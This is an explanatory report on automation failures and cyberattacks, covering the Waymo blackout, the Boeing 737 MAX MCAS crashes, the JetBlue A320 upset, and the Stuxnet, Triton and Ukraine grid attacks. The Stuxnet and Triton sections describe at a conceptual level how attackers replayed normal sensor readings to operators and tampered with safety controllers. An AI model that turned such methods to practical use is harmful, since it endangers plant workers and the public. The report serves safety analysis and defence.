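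During the outage, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in phases to avoid adding to the congestion. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Waymo later began sending its fleet information about power cuts, so that a car at a dark signal can account for the wider outage and cross more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests. It also leaves more of the decision to the software, which seems reasonable at a dark junction, where the rule is clear and a long wait causes problems. There is much less reason to hurry at a school bus, where waiting does very little harm.

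Sending information about outages addresses one kind of event that affects many cars at once, but other kinds could cause a similar rush of requests for help. Koopman told Reuters that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also turn off traffic lights, and it could block roads and cut the mobile network that carries those requests.

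## Flight controls acting on false data: Boeing 737 MAX and Airbus A320

An airliner cannot stop and ask for help as a robotaxi can, so if its flight controls act on false data, the crew must find the problem while still flying the plane. Two crews of the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, could not do both. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Java on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down because a single sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high.

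### Why Boeing added MCAS

The Independent explains that the MAX handles differently from earlier 737s because its engines are bigger and mounted further forward. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. At high angles of attack, the MAX's engine casings produce lift of their own, which helps to raise the nose. A pilot would then need less force to pull the aircraft closer to a stall, whereas certification rules require the opposite. Boeing added MCAS to correct the feel of the controls.

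MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It took the angle of attack from one of the two vanes on either side of the nose. If the angle was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in a little over nine seconds.

The pilot could reverse this with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could move the stabiliser again if the vane still showed a high angle, and Boeing set no limit on how many times this could happen.

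Pilots can also raise the nose by pulling back on the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. But the stabiliser is much larger, and once it has turned far enough, the elevators cannot overcome it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant for manoeuvres in which the pilot would already be pulling back.

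### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found a similar handling problem at low speed. Control surfaces have less effect in slow air, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5°. They also dropped the g-force condition, since an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without turning hard.

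The g-force condition had also served as a cross-check, whether or not anyone saw it that way. If an angle-of-attack vane fails in steady flight, it may show a dangerous angle, but the g-force stays normal, so the original MCAS would not have activated. After the change, one false reading was enough to activate it.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement had a 21° error that the installation test did not reveal, according to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019).

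MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on the next flight, to Jakarta. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, eventually used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor, and the aircraft landed safely. Afterwards the crew reported some of the faults, but not that they had used the switches or that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had been active throughout the flight. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor.

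The table covers that flight up to the first MCAS command. One trim unit is one degree of stabiliser angle, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:20:35 | Nose lifts off the runway; captain's stick shaker starts |
| 06:20:44 | First officer reports that the airspeeds disagree (164 and 173 knots) |
| 06:21:12 | First officer reports that the altitudes disagree (340 and 570 feet) |
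| 06:21:52 | First officer asks air traffic control for somewhere to hold, then reports a "flight control problem" |
| 06:22:33 | Flaps fully retract; MCAS moves the stabiliser for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units |
| 06:22:41 | Captain asks for the flaps to go out again |
| 06:22:44 | A pilot trims nose-up for 5 seconds, bringing the stabiliser to 4.7 units |
| 06:22:45 | Aircraft begins to descend at up to 3,570 feet (1,090 m) a minute, losing about 600 feet |

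Extending the flaps stopped MCAS, but the pilots could not have known why. At about 06:25 they retracted the flaps and MCAS started again. For almost six minutes the captain countered each nose-down movement with the trim switches and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet (1,500 m). MCAS activated more than 20 times in all. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too brief to undo the nose-down movements.

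The first activation suggests how quickly a pilot who did this could lose control of the aircraft. MCAS reduced the stabiliser trim by 2.3 units and the pilot restored 0.9, a net loss of 1.4. Four such cycles would reduce the trim from 6.1 units almost to zero. The aircraft hit the water at 06:31:54, about 11 minutes after take-off.

### The hazard assessment

The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators considered MCAS too dependent on a single sensor. That design had been acceptable under Boeing's hazard assessment.

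Certification rules limit how often a failure may occur according to its severity. A "catastrophic" failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload and reduces safety margins, may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. In a fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, that rating would have permitted one about every 36 days. Boeing did not expect them that often, and it assumed that pilots would deal with each one.

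Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and start correcting it within about three seconds. The crew of the Denpasar flight took more than three minutes to decide to cut off power to the stabiliser motor. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved by itself, but without the stick shaker and conflicting instrument readings that a failed angle-of-attack sensor also causes. A faulty stabiliser normally moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and then started again, so it did not look much like the emergency pilots had trained for.

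The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes warnings from inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report in harsh language, citing "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. But both warnings come from Boeing's own records, and they weaken any defence that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

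Boeing's three-second assumption followed FAA guidance, and other manufacturers used similar assumptions. It relied on the kind of sudden takeover by pilots that Bainbridge had warned against. After the crashes, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, mainly about testing how pilots respond when several alerts go off together. The Indonesian investigators repeated all seven, according to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

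### The missing alert and the missing pages

The MAX should have displayed the message "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in a 2020 software update.

The alert might have helped the mechanics more than the pilots. It would not have mentioned MCAS, and the pilots already had several other warnings to deal with. But KNKT found that only the maintenance procedure for an angle-of-attack disagreement would have fixed the aircraft. Without the alert, the Denpasar crew could not report a disagreement, and the mechanics in Jakarta worked on other possible causes.

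Neither the flight manual nor Lion Air's pilot training covered MCAS. Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about it, because the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser would deal with a failure. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. A page on MCAS could have told the crew of flight 610 that extending the flaps stopped the nose-down commands, though it might not have saved the flight.

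### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to recognise the failure and reminded pilots to use the cutoff switches. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75°, while the right one showed about 15°. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down twice before they cut power to the stabiliser. By then the stabiliser was well out of position. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the stabiliser very hard to move with the hand wheel. More than two minutes later, electric trim came back on, presumably because the crew had restored the power. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off.

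The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of it but disputed three other points:

- The Ethiopian bureau blamed a fault in the sensor. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane.
- The bureau said that crews lacked documentation on MCAS. The NTSB called this "misleading", because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.
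- The bureau suggested that the crew could not have recovered the aircraft. The NTSB replied that they could have done so with the procedures that existed at the time, FlightGlobal reports.

According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB thought the probable cause should also have included the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine power. France's investigation agency, the BEA, which had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, also published critical comments. Former NTSB member John Lauber said that ignoring the crew's actions meant missing safety lessons, according to *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, a newspaper report carried by AviationPros.

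The NTSB is probably right that the aircraft was recoverable. The crew could have reduced thrust and used electric trim to bring the stabiliser back before cutting its power. But certification required more than a possible recovery. Boeing's hazard rating assumed that almost any crew would recover, yet only one of the three crews who met a false MCAS activation did, and it had an extra pilot in the cockpit. Whether a bird hit the sensor matters for understanding the sensor's failure, but much less for judging MCAS, because birds will sometimes hit vanes on the outside of an aircraft and the software should have allowed for it.

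### The redesign and the court cases

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, according to Boeing's description in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. It activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every MAX, and regulators required simulator training.

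Comparing two sensors can reveal that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, because the software can switch MCAS off and the aircraft remains flyable. But the two angle-of-attack vanes, like other duplicated sensors, don't protect against someone deliberately falsifying both readings.

US prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government. They alleged that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The prosecutors agreed to put the case on hold in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only Boeing employee to stand trial over the matter, in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea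 deal. The department decided in 2025 to drop the charge in exchange for commitments worth more than $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the case that November, over the objections of many victims' families. In the same month, in the first civil trial over the crashes, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of a woman killed on flight 302.

### The JetBlue A320, October 2025

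On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet (10,700 m) from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when the nose of the Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four to five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet (30 m), but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, presumably because the movement was so abrupt. The crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the NTSB's account, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

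JetBlue identified the second of the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) as the source of the fault and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. In an A320, the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The two ELACs share this work with three other flight-control computers, and all five check one another's calculations, as Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) explains. The BEA says the drop probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other.

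### How radiation can corrupt a command

A computer stores numbers as ones and zeros, called bits. An energetic particle passing through a chip can flip one of them. If the computer stores the number 2 as 00000010 and the second bit from the left flips, the result is 01000010, which is 66. The flip doesn't damage the chip, and the computer may work perfectly a moment later, but until then it may act on the wrong number. More of these particles reach a computer at cruising altitude than near the ground, because the thinner air stops fewer of them.

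In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), an engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear describes several defences against corrupted data. Some memory can detect and correct flipped bits, but it does not protect numbers while the processor is using them. Three computers can do the same calculation, so that two can outvote one that is wrong. The landing gear software also kept three copies of every critical value, so that it could restore a corrupted copy from the others.

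A software change can make a computer more vulnerable to particle strikes by removing one of these defences or adding a function that lacks them. Daniels suspects that the ELAC's latest software, L104, introduced functions that the other computers did not cross-check. He describes this as a guess, but it fits Airbus's finding that only L104 had the weakness. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

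### Was it the Sun?

On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls." In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025) of the University of Surrey found this puzzling because radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. The largest burst in 20 years came on 11 November, when levels at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times normal. In *Struck by a cosmic ray*, an article on Space.com, Dyer suggested that one of the particles that constantly arrive from outside the solar system had hit the computer instead.

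Airbus described what strong solar radiation could do, without quite claiming that the Sun caused the JetBlue event. Its description may be true even if a cosmic ray, or something else, upset this particular computer. The cause affects how often the fault should occur. If it takes a solar storm, the danger is concentrated in a few days a year and many aircraft face it together, whereas if an ordinary cosmic ray is enough, the fault could occur on any flight.

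EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and the NTSB have been more cautious than Airbus was in its announcement. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) describes an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention the Sun. The NTSB's account describes the ELAC's software design as a possible factor. Investigators have examined the computers at Thales, the French company that makes them. They have also brought in advisers from Northrop Grumman LITEF, which makes navigation sensors, so they may be looking beyond the ELAC. The investigation was still open in August 2026 and had not established a probable cause.

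AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault in this aircraft's ELACs. If they can prove it, a single chance particle becomes a less convincing explanation for the descent. Thales told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*.

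### The order covering 6,000 aircraft

Airbus warned airlines in its alert of 28 November, *ATA 27* (2025), that in the worst case the ELAC could move the elevators hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure. It told them to go back to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight. European and US regulators made this mandatory the same day, though aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base.

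About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half of all A320-family jets in service. The repair was quick for most of them. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work and $255 in labour for each of about 550 US aircraft. Some older computers could not load the software on board, so mechanics had to replace them. The National (2025) reported fears that hundreds of jets would be out of service for weeks, but Airbus (2025) said fewer than 100 still needed the repair by 1 December. In July 2026 EASA replaced its emergency order with a permanent one, which bans L104 from the affected aircraft but lets airlines install other approved versions.

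Airbus and the regulators acted 29 days after an event that caused only minor injuries. The MAX stayed in service for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. In a December 2018 analysis that the House committee made public, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Airbus had an easier choice because it could return to software that had already flown safely. Boeing's repair took longer because it had no earlier version of the MAX to return to, but this doesn't explain why the aircraft carried passengers in the meantime.

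### Cross-checking sensors and computers

On the MAX, the computer received false data from one angle-of-attack vane, and comparing it with data from the other vane would have exposed the error. If Airbus is right about the A320, its sensors were accurate and the data was corrupted inside the computer, so more sensors would not have helped. Protection had to come from the aircraft's other computers, of which it already had several.

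They may have limited the damage, since the movement lasted only seconds and the pilots did not have to diagnose anything. But a computer that controls the elevators cannot simply switch itself off, as the redesigned MCAS can. Another computer has to take over, and the aircraft keeps moving while the system selects which computer's output to use.

An earlier Airbus accident exposed a weakness in this kind of checking. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down violently off Western Australia after one of its three air-data units sent false angle-of-attack readings. The flight-control software compared the three units and ignored a sudden spike for 1.2 seconds, but it accepted a second spike that arrived just as that period ended. The cause of the spikes remains unknown, though radiation is one possibility. Astronomy cites an official finding that this was the only such event in more than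 28 million flight hours. Unlike MCAS, the A330's software used extra sensors, but the aircraft's designers had not anticipated two false readings with that timing.

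## Attacks on plant controllers and safety systems: Stuxnet and Triton

Faulty or damaged sensors caused the false readings on the Boeing 737 MAX, but attackers deliberately created false readings at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Their program, Stuxnet, made the plant's controllers run its centrifuges in ways that could damage them, while the values available to the staff still looked normal. A Belarusian antivirus company reported Stuxnet in June 2010. In 2017, attackers put a program called Triton into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and accidentally shut the plant down.

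Researchers know much more about Stuxnet's code than about its effects. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), about 60% of them in Iran, so researchers had plenty of copies to examine. But Iran had not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) see the plant's control equipment closely enough to identify it.

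### What a centrifuge needs

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin rotor. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, describes the model at Natanz, the IR-1, as an obsolete European design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% could break in a year of normal operation, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

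An IR-1 needs two things to survive:

- **Very low pressure.** Extra gas puts more load on the spinning wall. If the pressure rises far enough, the gas turns solid on the wall and can throw the rotor off balance.
- **A steady speed.** The rotor breaks if it spins too fast. It also vibrates at certain lower speeds, which it has to pass through whenever it starts or stops, and it can break there too.

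Iran connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, each arranged in 15 stages. A crashing centrifuge releases a pulse of hot gas that can wreck its neighbours, so a protection system monitored vibration and closed three fast valves around any failing centrifuge. The rest of the cascade could then keep running. But closing off several centrifuges in one stage raises the pressure in the rest of that stage, so Iran also fitted exhaust valves that released excess gas into a dump system.

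### The pressure attack

The earliest known version of Stuxnet used this protection system to attack the centrifuges. It was in circulation by November 2007, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. The malware closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, while gas kept flowing into the other 54. The exhaust valves stayed shut, so the pressure rose.

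The attack stopped if the pressure near the point where gas entered the cascade reached five times its normal value. At that pressure the gas could turn solid, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The institute estimated the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760). Five times that is 100 to 150 torr, and the gas turns solid at about 130.

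Before the attack at Natanz began, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop to the operators' screens, the controller's legitimate program and any software alarms. Neither the staff nor the automatic protection had any reason to respond, and the legitimate program's commands no longer reached the valves. In the water tank example, by contrast, a frozen display deceived only the operator.

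Langner thinks the attackers also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the separate devices controlling the exhaust valves read high pressure as normal. He says this part is uncertain. He also believes the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early rather than destroy them immediately, because hundreds of centrifuges failing at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. The institute's calculation suggests a harsher attack that could have destroyed a limited number of machines each time.

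### The speed attack

The version that spread from 2009 changed the speed of the rotors instead of the pressure. It commanded an increase from about 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute (rpm) during a 15-minute attack. About 27 days later, it commanded a slowdown almost to a stop, followed by a return to normal speed.

The wall of an IR-1 centrifuge normally moves at about 334 metres per second, close to the speed of sound. At 84,600 rpm it would move at 443 metres per second, and Albright and colleagues put the aluminium's limit at 440 to 450 metres per second. Stress on the wall grows with the square of its speed, so this one-third increase in speed would raise the stress by about three-quarters.

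The rotors may never have reached that speed. By Albright and colleagues' figures, they could gain only about 19,000 rpm in 15 minutes, reaching between 79,000 and 83,000 rpm depending on their starting speed. Vibration might still have broken them. The slowdown may have fallen even further short of its target, because the rotors lose speed so gradually that they may have dropped by less than 12,000 rpm before the attack ended.

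Langner found that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the pressure attack, although many accounts say it also did so during the speed attack. The speed attack instead suspended the controller's normal program. The speeds stored in the controller's memory then stopped updating, and any screen showing them would have kept the last normal value. This would have looked normal because a centrifuge's speed is supposed to stay constant.

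Langner argues that people in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The change would have been harder to hear if the rotors lost only a fraction of their speed.

The protection system kept working during the speed attack, so it could still isolate centrifuges that broke. Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found nothing in the code to stop the plant from emptying gas from its centrifuges in an emergency. Langner takes the working protection system as further evidence that the attackers did not want a catastrophe, since they already had the means to disable it.

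### How many centrifuges broke?

| Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A "limited number" | Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president | Public statement, November 2010 |
| About 1,000 | Albright and colleagues | IAEA reports of centrifuges disconnected or removed in late 2009 or early 2010 |
| Up to 30, or possibly 54, in a cascade of 164 | Institute for Science and International Security | Calculation of what the pressure attack could do |
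| A two-year delay to the nuclear programme | Langner | His own estimate |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The institute's figures for the pressure attack describe what it could have done to one cascade. Up to 20% of the centrifuges did crash in the early period of operation, which is close to 30 out of 164 (18%), but the institute says incompetent operation could also explain this.

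The figure of 1,000 is the best supported. Between November 2009 and the end of January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, known as A26. About 5,900 centrifuges had been running or under vacuum in November. At the normal breakage rate of 10% a year, about 150 of them would fail in three months, so a loss of 1,000 would be six or seven times the expected number. One speed in Stuxnet's code also matches the normal speed of an IR-1 almost exactly.

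But the IAEA reports don't give the reason the centrifuges were disconnected. Iran was also removing machines from two cascades in another section which, as far as those reports show, had never operated. A26 may have contained badly made centrifuges, although Albright and colleagues point out that this would not explain why they ran for so long first. The neighbouring section ran fairly normally throughout. The plant's output of enriched uranium even rose during those three months, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

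Stuxnet probably caused much of the damage in A26, but nobody has published evidence from the plant that would prove it. It is also hard to tell from the number of broken centrifuges how much time Iran lost. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges in operation and another 5,000 in stock. Langner thinks that even destroying every working machine at once would not have delayed the programme by more than two years.

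### Discovery and attribution

Stuxnet's designers could count on the IR-1 centrifuge's poor reputation. Iranian engineers were used to breakages, so a few more broken machines looked like the usual trouble. The protection system's central screen showed isolated centrifuges as grey dots so routinely that the dots appeared in official press photographs.

The program was eventually discovered because it spread. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, but they were still exposed to the computers and removable drives that people carried in. The later versions copied themselves much more freely than the first and soon infected companies that had nothing to do with uranium. Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's nuclear agency, said his staff had caught the program before it could do harm. Six days later Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems with some centrifuges.

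Langner attributes Stuxnet to the United States, partly because testing it would have required a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, which few organisations could build. He also relies on a 2012 report by David Sanger of *The New York Times*, to whom high-ranking officials described the operation. That makes American involvement very likely, although the code itself shows only that its makers knew the plant extremely well.

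### Triton and the safety system

Petro Rabigh is a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its safety system, a Triconex made by the French company Schneider Electric, monitored the plant for dangerous conditions. If enough of its devices detected one, the system shut equipment down without waiting for a human, according to the energy news service E&E News.

An attack that stops production costs money, but usually leaves the plant in a safe state. Disabling the safety system may have no visible effect. Suppose an intruder disables the float switch on the water tank. The controller still stops the pump at 4 m every day, so the water doesn't reach the switch at 4.5 m. The tank overflows only when something else fails, such as the level sensor.

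If the controller also fails to stop the pump once in ten years, and the switch fails one time in a hundred when it is needed, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Without a working switch, it overflows once in ten years, and the owners may not find out that the switch isn't working until that happens. An attacker who also controls the pump can cause an overflow without waiting for a fault.

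Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the Triton attack on the Petro Rabigh refinery, said the worst case was an explosion or a release of hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. E&E News reports that the attackers had also reached the control system that ran the plant, so they may have been able to cause a dangerous condition and stop the safety system from responding to it.

### How the attackers shut the plant down

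At 7:43 pm on 4 August 2017, the safety system shut down part of the complex. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The fault was in the safety system, and no problem with the process itself has been reported.

Triton had infected six of the plant's controllers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), each controller had redundant processors that checked their program code against one another. The code failed this check, so the system brought the plant to a safe state. Presumably the attackers had not managed to alter the code consistently across the processors.

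NIST's warning that redundancy may not stop a deliberate attack still holds, because a more careful attacker might have altered every copy in the same way. The rule for handling a disagreement between processors saved Petro Rabigh. The designers had decided that a safety system should stop the plant if its own program could no longer be trusted, so the controllers did not have to determine which processor was right, or whether the cause was a fault or an intruder. An airliner's flight computer cannot respond to a disagreement by shutting down the aircraft in flight.

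Two other defences had already failed. The plant was supposed to separate its office network from the network that ran the process, but a badly configured firewall left a path between them. The safety controllers also had physical keys that could block changes to their programs. The attackers could alter only the controllers whose keys had been left in the position that allowed changes.

Idaho National Laboratory puts the outage at ten days and the lost revenue at about $938,000. The revenue figure seems too low for the "complete shutdown of the facility" the laboratory describes. Petro Rabigh's sales were more than $9 billion a year, or about $1 million an hour, so the loss would equal less than an hour of sales. Either most of the complex kept running, as E&E News' account suggests, or the figure leaves out most of the loss.

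### Why engineers missed the first attack

The August shutdown was the second. In early June, one Triconex controller had tripped on a Saturday evening during Ramadan, when only a skeleton crew was on duty, and the plant was offline for about a week. Engineers attributed the shutdown to an equipment fault and restarted the plant, and the attackers remained in the network for another two months.

Gutmanis and Schneider disagree about who was responsible. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Gutmanis said the June investigation was insufficient because it covered the controller's mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. He said Schneider had examined the equipment and blamed a mechanical failure.

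Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) includes Schneider's reply that it had not been on site to inspect the controllers. The customer had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory. Schneider could test only whether the processors worked, and they did. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant before taking the controller away.

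If the memory was empty, the laboratory could not have found Triton. But by Schneider's account, the laboratory found no fault in the equipment either. The shutdown was therefore unexplained, because a working safety controller had shut down a plant where everything else seemed normal. Someone should then have examined the computers that could change the controller's program, which were still at the plant.

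It was reasonable to suspect a fault at first, because equipment often fails and nobody had publicly documented an attack on this kind of safety system. A single controller trip could have been chance, but six controllers tripping together in August suggested a common cause, and this time the investigators examined the network.

There were many warning signs, including an antivirus alert about one of the intruders' tools and connections from the office network to the engineers' workstations. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that Petro Rabigh could have understood the attack within ten days if staff had noticed the more visible signs. The laboratory made this estimate in hindsight, already knowing which signs mattered.

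### Who attacked Petro Rabigh?

Investigators first suspected Iran, which had a motive and whose hackers had probed the company's networks. In October 2018 the security company FireEye instead linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state research institute in Moscow. FireEye had "high confidence" in this link, partly because someone using an internet address registered to the institute had been reading about Triton. But it said it had no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton.

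The motive is still unclear. Russia's relations with Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and some observers think the attackers used the plant to practise for other targets.

The United States sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, calling it "connected to the destructive Triton malware", according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2020) said the legal ground was that the institute had engaged in significant activities undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government.

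In March 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the charges, which include conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to make the safety system unsafe while it appeared to work normally, and that a fault in their attack caused both emergency shutdowns. They also accuse the group of trying unsuccessfully in 2018 to hack a US company that ran similar refineries. The State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million.

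The indictment's claims are allegations, and it does not name the refinery. Hart Energy reports that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh. The infected controllers and the two shutdowns are well established, but the attackers' final aim remains uncertain. FireEye thought the activity was consistent with a state preparing for an attack, and sources told E&E News that the intruders probably wanted to keep their access until they needed it. They could have used that access to cause an explosion, but no published evidence shows that anyone had ordered one.

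### The operator's view and the last barrier

Stuxnet damaged the process and hid the damage from operators. Triton attacked the equipment meant to act if the process became dangerous, rather than the process itself. As far as anyone knows, the operators' screens at Petro Rabigh were accurate, but they did not show that the safety system had changed.

The US Department of Homeland Security considered Triton's ability to compromise a safety system nearly unprecedented. Stuxnet's pressure attack had done something similar ten years earlier, when it took over the system meant to limit damage to the centrifuges. According to Langner, engineers usually speak of a safety system when a failure could hurt people or the environment, whereas the system at Natanz existed mainly to protect equipment and keep production going.

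A gauge connected directly to the pipes that bypassed the infected controllers could have exposed the pressure attack, because it would have shown the pressure rising while the screens showed it steady. At Petro Rabigh, an extra gauge would have shown the same readings as the screens. The staff there needed a way to check the safety system's program against a trusted copy, and they needed to keep its key in the position that blocked changes. A mechanical relief valve also helps at a plant like this, because it opens under pressure and has no program to alter, though it cannot do everything a safety system does. These precautions are old but still relevant, since intruders altered shutdown and alarm logic at American water systems in 2026.

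## Attacks on electricity supply: Ukraine and Poland

Stuxnet's makers had to understand one plant in great detail, but an intruder in an electricity company's control system can cut power by opening a circuit breaker, a command that the staff use routinely.

A circuit breaker is a large switch that connects or disconnects a power line, a transformer or a whole district. Many breakers stand in substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage, often with no staff on site. An operator in a distant control room selects a breaker on the display and commands it to open or close. A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation, passes on the command and reports the breaker's position. Protective relays can also open breakers. Like the float switch on the water tank, they act without waiting for a person. They measure the current and other conditions, and if they detect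 a danger such as a short circuit, they disconnect the equipment before a transformer burns or a line melts.

### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 pm on 23 December 2015, operators at a regional power company in Ukraine saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. At about the same time, the intruders sent commands to a second company's control software, and half an hour later they took over the screens of a third. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

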